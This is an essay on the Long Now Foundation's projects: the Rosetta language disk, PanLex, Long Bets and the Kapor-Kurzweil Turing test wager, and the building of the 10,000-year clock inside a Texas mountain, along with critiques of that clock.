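The opening chapters of Genesis suit the same method. Names such as Eden and Euphrates sound similar in many translations, so they could give a reader the first few letters of an unknown script. The sentence that ends each of the six days of creation hardly changes except for the number, so a reader could find the number words by comparing the six versions. The disk also has Swadesh lists, which linguists use to collect words for the same 100 to 200 basic meanings, such as "water" and "hand", in every language. Someone who could read one list could use it to work out the words in all the others.

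All this requires a reader who knows at least one language on the disk. Long Now hopes that at least one of the eight languages on the front will still be recoverable in 1,000 years, which seems likely given how many people speak them and how much has been written in them.

The 13,500 pages cover 1,500 languages, so each language gets an average of nine pages for its maps, grammar, word list and texts. That might be enough to identify a language and begin deciphering an inscription, but not to learn to speak it. A translation of Genesis may also differ from the way people normally talk, so the project's first head, the artist and linguist Jim Mason, added creation stories in native languages. The collection also includes transcribed oral narratives.

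### From archive to "life support"

The project first aimed to document 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Mason found that no central library of Genesis translations existed, so the staff and dozens of graduate students scanned what they could find in university libraries. A $1 million grant from the National Science Foundation then paid for a much larger online archive. The Long Now Foundation dates the grant to 2003 and the project's own website to 2004. By 2005 the archive had reached 2,500 languages, and it grew to more than 70,000 pages. The disk covers 1,500 languages and is about a fifth as long.

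An early disk left Earth before the project finished the main one. The European Space Agency was preparing a comet probe also called Rosetta, and asked the foundation for a disk because of the shared name. The foundation supplied one with 6,000 pages. The probe launched in March 2004, reached Comet 67P in 2014 and came down on it in September 2016. The foundation predicted that the disk would stay with the comet for hundreds of millions of years. This is optimistic, because Jupiter changed the comet's orbit as recently as 1959, and comets on such orbits rarely last even a million years.

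The foundation planned to make many copies of the disk and scatter them around the Earth, following the archivists' rule that "Lots of Copies Keep 'em Safe", but it did not get far. It completed the first five disks in 2008 and priced them at $25,000 each. In 2011 it made ten with text on only one side, and in 2016 it released a wearable version, about two centimeters across, with over 1,000 languages. It had sold the first hundred wearable disks by late 2017. The foundation also started selling the collection on DVD in 2009. This was the cheapest way to own it, though the foundation had dismissed DVDs as unsuitable for long-term storage a year earlier.

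In January 2017 the Long Now Foundation listed the Rosetta Project among the projects on "life support", which it kept going with general funds and occasional small grants. It also reported that most of its digital preservation projects were dormant for lack of money and resources. The foundation had largely stopped working on the problem discussed at the 1998 conference, although the problem remained.

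The Rosetta Project still exists. In February 2023 the foundation was finishing a new edition of the wearable disk. In 2026 Long Now's *Donate* page still links to the project's website and lists a Rosetta pendant, valued at $150, among its gifts to donors. But the foundation does not list Rosetta among the activities that donations support. The project now seems to consist mainly of its existing archive and the pendant.

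### PanLex

PanLex, a database of words, joined the Rosetta Project at Long Now in 2011. The Rosetta Project's *PanLex joins Rosetta at Long Now* describes PanLex's aim as linking all the words of all languages, so that a user can translate any word into any other language. PanLex does not attempt to translate whole sentences. A later Long Now Foundation article says that three linguists in a Berkeley office had combined 2,500 dictionaries covering 5,700 languages and 25 million words.

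Most pairs of languages have no dictionary, so PanLex connects them through other languages. If one dictionary translates a Quechua word into Spanish and another translates the Spanish word into Swahili, the database can suggest a Swahili translation of the Quechua word. Words with several meanings can produce wrong translations. For example, the French *printemps* (the season) translates to the English "spring", which can translate to the German *Feder* (a metal spring). Comparing routes through several languages reduces such mistakes, because the same double meaning rarely occurs in all of them.

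As of 2026, PanLex describes itself as a nonprofit that is still adding words and languages, and Long Now no longer lists it among its projects. Other researchers use its data. For example, *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a test of how well language models understand and produce words, took 5,731 language pairs from PanLex and 240 and 177 from its two other sources. PanLex has probably been more useful to researchers than the disk, although it is the kind of digital record that the disk was meant to outlast.

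### Long Bets and the Turing test

The founders had suggested that their library could record decisions with long-term consequences. Long Bets, which Brand and Kelly launched in 2002, records predictions in a similar way. One person publishes a prediction with reasons, another publishes a reply, and both put up money that goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Wired reported in May 2002 that Brand and Kelly hoped to improve collective foresight by making forecasters accountable, since people tend to remember only the predictions that came true. In the best-known bet, the investor Warren Buffett wagered in 2008 that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. The stakes were $1 million, and Buffett won.

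In the first bet on the site, Mitchell Kapor, one of the foundation's first board members, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. A machine passes the test if human judges cannot tell it from a person in conversation. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and experience, which a computer could not pick up from text. Kurzweil expected faster computers and a better understanding of the brain to make passing the test possible. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

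*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the detailed conditions the two men agreed on. Three judges each chat by text for two hours with the machine and for two hours with each of three people. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. It also has to rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem. This is much harder than the five-minute tests that chatbots have already passed, because a judge has two hours to look for inconsistencies.

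The bet was still open in October 2025. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 of them gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. A Manifold prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, had him at 60 percent in July 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, which favors Kurzweil, but he still needs someone to organize 24 hours of interviews under the agreed rules before the end of 2029.

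### Members, money and leadership

The foundation reported in 2017 that most of its general funding came from private grants and a growing share came from members. It had started the membership program in 2007 and signed up 1,000 people within a few months. About 2019, Roland Berger's *The futurists changing the way we look at time* reported more than 10,000 members in 63 countries. In 2026 the cheapest membership costs $12 a month, and the most expensive level starts at $1,000 a year.

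Members mainly support talks, publications and a meeting place. Brand started the monthly lectures in 2003, with Eno as the first speaker, and more than 400 people have since given talks. In 2014 the foundation opened The Interval, a bar, café and event space at Fort Mason in San Francisco. It has about 30,000 visitors a year and holds a few thousand books for restarting civilization after a collapse. This collection is the closest the foundation has come to the physical library mentioned in its original name, but it is not an archive built to last as long as the Clock.

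Rose ran the foundation until the end of 2022. According to Long Now's *Honoring Alexander Rose*, he left after 26 years to concentrate on the Clock and on research into the world's oldest organizations. His successor, Rebecca Lendl, had helped other nonprofits through periods of change. In 2026 Long Now's *How Institutions Learn* announced that she would step down that September and that the board was looking for a new executive director. The board's chair, Mick Costigan, once worked at Global Business Network and now leads a team studying possible futures at the software company Salesforce. Brand, Eno and Kelly are still on the board, and Hillis has emeritus status.

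The announcement's claim that the foundation came through its first generational transition "stronger, sharper" is premature, because three of the original board members still serve and the first director from outside the founding group stayed for less than four years.

### What Rose learned from old organizations

Rose took up Carlston's early concern about how to design an institution to last as long as the Clock. Rose (2021) presented the Organizational Continuity Project, which the foundation set up in 2019 to study organizations that have lasted for centuries and draw lessons for newer ones. In *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years*, Rose concedes that some of their habits, such as keeping a hotel in one family, may not transfer easily. Long Now also can't count on customers in every generation, as a hotel can, and has to keep persuading donors that the distant future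 matters.

His main conclusion is that lasting organizations keep changing. *Worth Your Attention 28* (2020) quotes him as saying that the crux is "how do you get good at reinvention and retooling?" In Long Now's *Long Lived Institutions*, he argues that a system needs to fail in small ways and recover without collapsing. He also cites former board member Katherine Fulton's point that the handover between generations is often the most dangerous moment, and that its success depends largely on rules the founders set at the start.

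This advice is sensible, but a study of survivors cannot show that it works. Many organizations that reinvented themselves have failed, and some old companies may have survived through luck, a good location or a product people kept buying. To find out which habits matter, Rose would have to compare the survivors with similar organizations of the same age that failed, and most of those left few records.

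## The clock inside the Texas mountain, 2005 to 2026

Long Now had a site for the full-scale clock years before anyone offered to pay for the machine. In 1998 board members and friends searched the American Southwest, and Roger Kennedy, a former director of the National Park Service, suggested eastern Nevada, near Great Basin National Park. The foundation bought 180 acres of mountaintop there in 1999. The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti reports in *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond* (2022) that the money came from founders of Lotus, Sun Microsystems and Priceline.com. The site is high, dry and remote, which should help a machine survive. Hillis also valued its dark skies and its bristlecone pines, which can live for almost 5,000 years.

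Bezos and Hillis were already friends, and Bezos had helped sponsor Long Bets. Tweney (2011) writes in the *Wired* feature *How to Make a Clock Run for 10,000 Years* that around 2005 the two began planning a clock on Bezos's ranch in West Texas. Bezos told Tweney that long-term thinking makes impossible problems approachable. Nobody could end world hunger in five years, he said, but in 200 years people might have a chance. He said he preferred the clock to a more conventional charity because other billionaires were already funding malaria research and human rights. Nobody else was going to build the clock, he argued, though that is a good reason only if it is worth building.

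Hillis explained in 2024 that the team first thought of the Texas clock as practice for the one in Nevada. But building inside a remote mountain was so difficult, and even a practice clock needed such good materials, that they ended up making a real one. They had changed their minds by 2011, when the Long Now Foundation's *Clock site in Texas* announced the excavation of "our first 10,000 Year Clock". Ialenti writes that the project moved to Texas after Bezos announced his funding in 2011, but drilling there had started in 2009.

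The Nevada land became a research site. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Art & Science at the Nevada Bristlecone Preserve* (2026), scientists have run a line of eight monitoring stations across the area since 2012, stretching over the mountains from one valley floor to another. Every ten minutes the stations record temperature, soil moisture and other conditions that affect how the pines grow. The site also holds part of *Centuries of the Bristlecone*, a work by the artist Jonathon Keats that measures time by the trees' growth. Hillis still expects the foundation to build something on the mountain eventually, perhaps an open-air clock facing the stars.

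### Cutting the shaft and the stairs

The Texas site is a limestone ridge in the Sierra Diablo mountains, above the launch site of Bezos's space company, Blue Origin. The rock is hard and seismically stable, and the ridge faces south, toward the noon Sun. Bezos told Tweney that the launch site's position was a poetic coincidence.

The Long Now Foundation's timeline dates the first test drilling to May 2009 and the start of construction to 2010. Workers dug a horizontal tunnel into the base of the ridge and then made the vertical shaft by raise boring, a method mining companies use for ventilation shafts. They drilled a narrow pilot hole 500 feet down from the top until it met the tunnel. Then they attached a cutting bit over 12 feet wide to the bottom of the drill and pulled it up through the mountain, while the broken rock fell into the tunnel. They finished the tunnel and the shaft in 2012.

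The spiral staircase runs around the wall of the shaft and gradually narrows, so every cut is different and the job needed a new machine. Stuart Kendall, a Seattle stonecutter, designed a robot arm with a diamond saw, mounted on a platform in the middle of the shaft. For each step, the saw cut deep slots in the rock, leaving slices a couple of inches thick for workers to knock out. The platform then moved down a few inches for the next step. Tweney reported that the job might take a year. Rose told the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2026), in *Ep144 "How do things last?" Part 2*, that it took two years and that the staircase is more than 400 feet tall.

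On February 20, 2018, Bezos announced that installation had begun and posted a video of it (Fortune, 2018). That December, Rose said in The Hustle's *The organization building a 10,000-year clock funded by Jeff Bezos* that the digging was basically done and the team was taking another section of the clock into the mountain every few months. As many as 40 people had worked on the site at once.

Reports of the clock's height range from 80 to 500 feet. The 500 feet is the depth of the shaft. The 80 feet in GeekWire's report is the height Rose gave for the 60,000-pound chime mechanism alone. In *Clock in the Mountain*, Kelly put the whole machine at roughly 200 feet, but in 2026 Rose described it as stretching from the bottom of the shaft to the top.

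### When it will run and what it costs

In the same December 2018 interview, Rose said he expected "a year or so" more of installation and then a year of commissioning, after which people could start to visit. He later contacted The Hustle to say that this did not mean the clock would open to the public in two years. A Long Now spokesman told GeekWire that the foundation had never given a completion estimate in hundreds of interviews.

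The work took longer than Rose expected. In January 2023 he told McCarty Carino (2023), in *A clock for the next civilization*, that the clock "still has a ways to go". In February 2024 Hillis expected it to be fully operational "in the next few years". In March 2026, more than seven years after Rose's two-year estimate, Rose described the clock to Eagleman as still under construction. Neither the builders nor any news outlet has reported that it has started running.

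Hillis adds that the clock may never be "completed", because he wants later generations to keep changing it, as the Egyptians did with the Sphinx. He also expects several years of fine-tuning. That makes it hard to say when the project is finished, but the builders could still announce when the clock starts keeping time.

The cost is just as uncertain. Bezos budgeted $42 million in 2011, a figure news reports still repeat, but he expected to exceed it even then. Hillis wrote in 2024 that the clock had cost much more than he originally guessed, and that the underground space had cost more than the clock itself. The stair-cutting robot, for example, was not in the original budget. Hillis gave no total and said that nobody yet knew the final cost.

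### The yearly tick and the cuckoo

The clock the team designed ticks every ten seconds, but Hillis's 1995 description of one that ticks once a year, with a cuckoo every thousand years, has persisted. Rose repeated it to The Hustle. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Jeff Bezos Spend $42M To Build A Massive Clock* (2024) attributes it to Bezos's website, which presents it only as what Hillis originally wanted. In 2026 Rose told Eagleman that the yearly tick and the cuckoo belonged to the original "poetic version".

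The machinery that Tweney and Kelly describe has no cuckoo, but future generations could build one in the room set aside for the clock's 1,000-year anniversary. Bezos's letter on the 10,000 Year Clock site describes five rooms cut into the mountain, for the anniversaries of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. The one-year room is for an orrery that runs once a year at solar noon and shows the planets and the space probes of the twentieth century. Bezos asked the public for ideas for the ten-year room and left the other three to future generations. Each of those three has a mechanical connection to supply power and a signal at the right moment.

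### A visit

Hillis imagines that visitors will need a guide and a very early start to wind the clock in time to hear it ring at noon. The trail climbs almost 2,000 feet above the valley floor, through desert with rattlesnakes and mountain lions. Hikers can see the site from far away, but it disappears from view as they get closer. They have to squeeze through a narrow slot and climb a cliff on chain ladders to reach what looks like the entrance to an old mine. Inside, a ladder goes down into a natural cave, and a hole at the back leads to a tunnel with two doors. The second door opens only after the first has closed. This keeps out dust and animals, and Hillis also wants going through the doors to feel like leaving the ordinary world behind.

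In Kelly's account, visitors then climb the staircase past five tons of stone weights and a capstan that takes two or three people to turn. They pass the chime mechanism's twenty wheels and the bells, then reach the clock's face, which is about eight feet across. After winding it to the present, they can make a rubbing of the date, climb out at the summit and hike back down.

Hillis made the clock hard to visit because he thinks things survive longest in places few people go, and because he wants a pilgrimage that not everybody will complete. He also made the clock difficult to photograph. The difficulty may make a visit more memorable, but it also means that very few people will have one. Long Now opened a waiting list in 2011 and promised its members priority, but in 2024 Hillis wrote that the details of visiting were still undecided.

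He agrees that the world also needs a 10,000-year clock that is easier to reach. Tweney reported in 2011 that the Smithsonian had agreed to house one in Washington if Long Now could find someone to pay for it. In 2024 Hillis said only that the Smithsonian had "expressed interest", although Rose had told McCarty Carino that a prototype went on display at its Air and Space Museum in October 2022.

### Who will look after it

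Long Now says it has never spent its own money on building the clocks, and that it has not taken on owning or maintaining them, apart from the ones on display at The Interval. Hillis describes the foundation's role as stewardship of the whole program, which made the idea credible enough for someone to fund. He argues that caretaking needs a different kind of organization, with different skills, and that the Texas clock will need more money than Long Now has.

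Hillis does not name an organization that will look after the clock, which is a large gap in the plan. The clock is on Bezos's land, so for now the responsibility presumably rests with him, and later with whoever owns the ranch. Long Now has spent years working on an institution that lasts as long as the clock, which Rose considers the harder problem, but that institution will not look after the clock.

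Hillis says the caretaker's main job will be to protect the clock from vandals. Rose told McCarty Carino that people are far more likely to destroy the clock or scrap it for metal than time is to wear it away. Neglect is another risk. Kelly mentions that the first prototype has sometimes gone unwound at the Science Museum in London, even though the museum has a professional staff and steady visitors.

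### Is 10,000 years too long?

The philosopher Graeme Forbes argued in The Conversation in 2018 that the Clock encourages people to think on the wrong scale. He agreed that companies should look beyond the next quarter and governments beyond the next election, but he wanted people to think in decades and centuries. Things matter to people as part of a life plan, a society or a civilization, he wrote, and a 10,000-year view removes people from all three, making it hard to see why railways, pensions or even countries should matter. Forbes cited the philosopher Thomas Nagel's warning that seeing oneself as a small and temporary speck produces an attitude "approaching indifference", and concluded that thinking on the Clock's scale leads to "paralysis, rather than responsibility".

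The pendulum should drift by only about five minutes in a year without sunlight, so Forbes was wrong to call the clock potentially the world's most inaccurate, with an error of up to 12 hours.

Hillis did not mention Forbes in his 2024 answers, but he predicted the opposite. He wrote that the 10,000-year frame reminds people how big the future is, which makes the future worth trying to improve, and that a longer view gives them "more leverage". The claim about leverage is doubtful. A small action can have large effects over thousands of years, but people can only make use of that if they know which actions will help, and nobody can predict effects that far ahead.

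A better reply is that the Clock's supporters rarely ask anyone to plan for millennia. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in Kim's *Thinking Long Term*, Bezos said that institutions should extend their planning from five years to between 10 and 25. Rose hopes that people who hear about the Clock will consider turning a one-year project into a hundred-year one. Forbes recommends the same horizons. Rose also shares some of Forbes's worry about scale, which is partly why Long Now stopped at 10,000 years.

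The remaining disagreement is about psychology. A symbol that lasts 10,000 years might make a 25-year plan seem modest and achievable, or it might make the plan seem pointless. Forbes's only evidence of paralysis is the quotation from Nagel. The clock's builders spent years on it without becoming indifferent, but they had chosen the work and had a definite task.

The novelist Michael Chabon connected the Clock to family life in *The Omega Glory* (2006), written when Long Now still planned to build it in Nevada. Chabon had grown up with hopeful and grim ideas of the future from science fiction, theme parks and school textbooks. His eight-year-old son expected the world to end, and saw some justice in it. When Chabon told him about the Clock, the boy asked whether there would really be people in 10,000 years. Chabon said yes, without knowing whether it was true. He argued that parents are betting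 that somebody will still be there when the Clock runs down.

This puts the distant future back into a context where things matter. Parents care about their children, who will care about theirs, and so on to the year 12006, without anyone having to consider the whole span at once. But the same argument gives parents little reason to think about that year, since they can do their part by caring for the next two or three generations, which is again Forbes's medium term. Chabon also thought the Clock might achieve its main purpose "without ever being built at all". If so, his essay supports telling people about the Clock, as Teller suggested, more than paying to build it.

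### A billionaire's monument

Other critics have objected mainly to Bezos. Ialenti cites the philosopher Michelle Bastian, who in 2012 contrasted the Clock with "the clock of Amazon", a world of one-click orders, rushed warehouse work and short-term jobs. In 2018 the writer Anna Wiener described the Long Now Clock as luxury art. In 2020 the political scientist David Karpf called it a "Gilded Age distraction" in *Wired*, which had published Hillis's proposal. According to McCarty Carino, Karpf saw both the Clock and Blue Origin as escapist fantasies that keep the wealthy from helping with present problems.

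Ialenti takes a position between the critics and the admirers. He concedes that few people would choose a giant clock over spending on climate change, and that the technology industry profits from the short-term habits the Clock is supposed to correct. But he points out that privileged patrons also built cathedrals and pyramids, which people still find fascinating, and that opinions of monuments change. In 1599 the writer Samuel Daniel called Stonehenge a "huge dumb heape", and UNESCO now lists it as world heritage. Ialenti therefore advises patience in judging the Clock. That is sensible advice about its future reputation, but it does not answer Karpf, who asked what Bezos could do with the money now. Ialenti also compares the Clock with the film *The Smurfs 2*, which had a budget of $105 million, but he relies on the 2011 figure for the Clock.

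People at Long Now told Ialenti that the Clock was a "piece of theater" and that it succeeded when critics argued about it. Rose similarly told McCarty Carino that people who explain why the Clock might not work have already started thinking about the long term. This defense is too easy, because if praise and criticism both count as success, nothing anyone says about the Clock could show that it had failed.

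### Whether it changes anyone's thinking

The Hustle asked Rose why the money should not go to problems that exist now. He replied that if people only feed the hungry, there will always be hungry people, and that the project is meant to address the root cause by "changing the way people think". His argument for the spending therefore depends on the Clock having that effect.

Hillis wrote in 2024 that the Clock was "already starting to work". As evidence, he mentioned what people had told him in conversation, the Clock's appearance in children's books, and other people designing their own versions. He cited no survey or experiment, and the people who approach him to talk about the Clock are probably the ones it has impressed most. The builders are probably unrepresentative in the same way. The machinist Chris Rand told Tweney that planned obsolescence now bothered him, but he had been working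 on the project since 1997.

Ialenti's visit to Nevada provides some evidence in the other direction. He joined Long Now staff, donors and members on a camping trip to the site, where they talked about Easter Island, science fiction and reviving the mammoth but barely mentioned the Clock. When he asked about it, they responded with "a collective shrug". They were still interested in the distant future, and the Clock may have first drawn some of them to the foundation, but by then they were paying it little attention.

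Bezos expects much less of the clock than Hillis does. He told Fridman that if the clock ever influences people to think further ahead, that "won't happen for hundreds of years". This is hard to reconcile with his reason for building it. He told Tweney that people need longer attention spans now because technology has made their problems so much bigger, but an influence that takes centuries would come too late to help with those problems.
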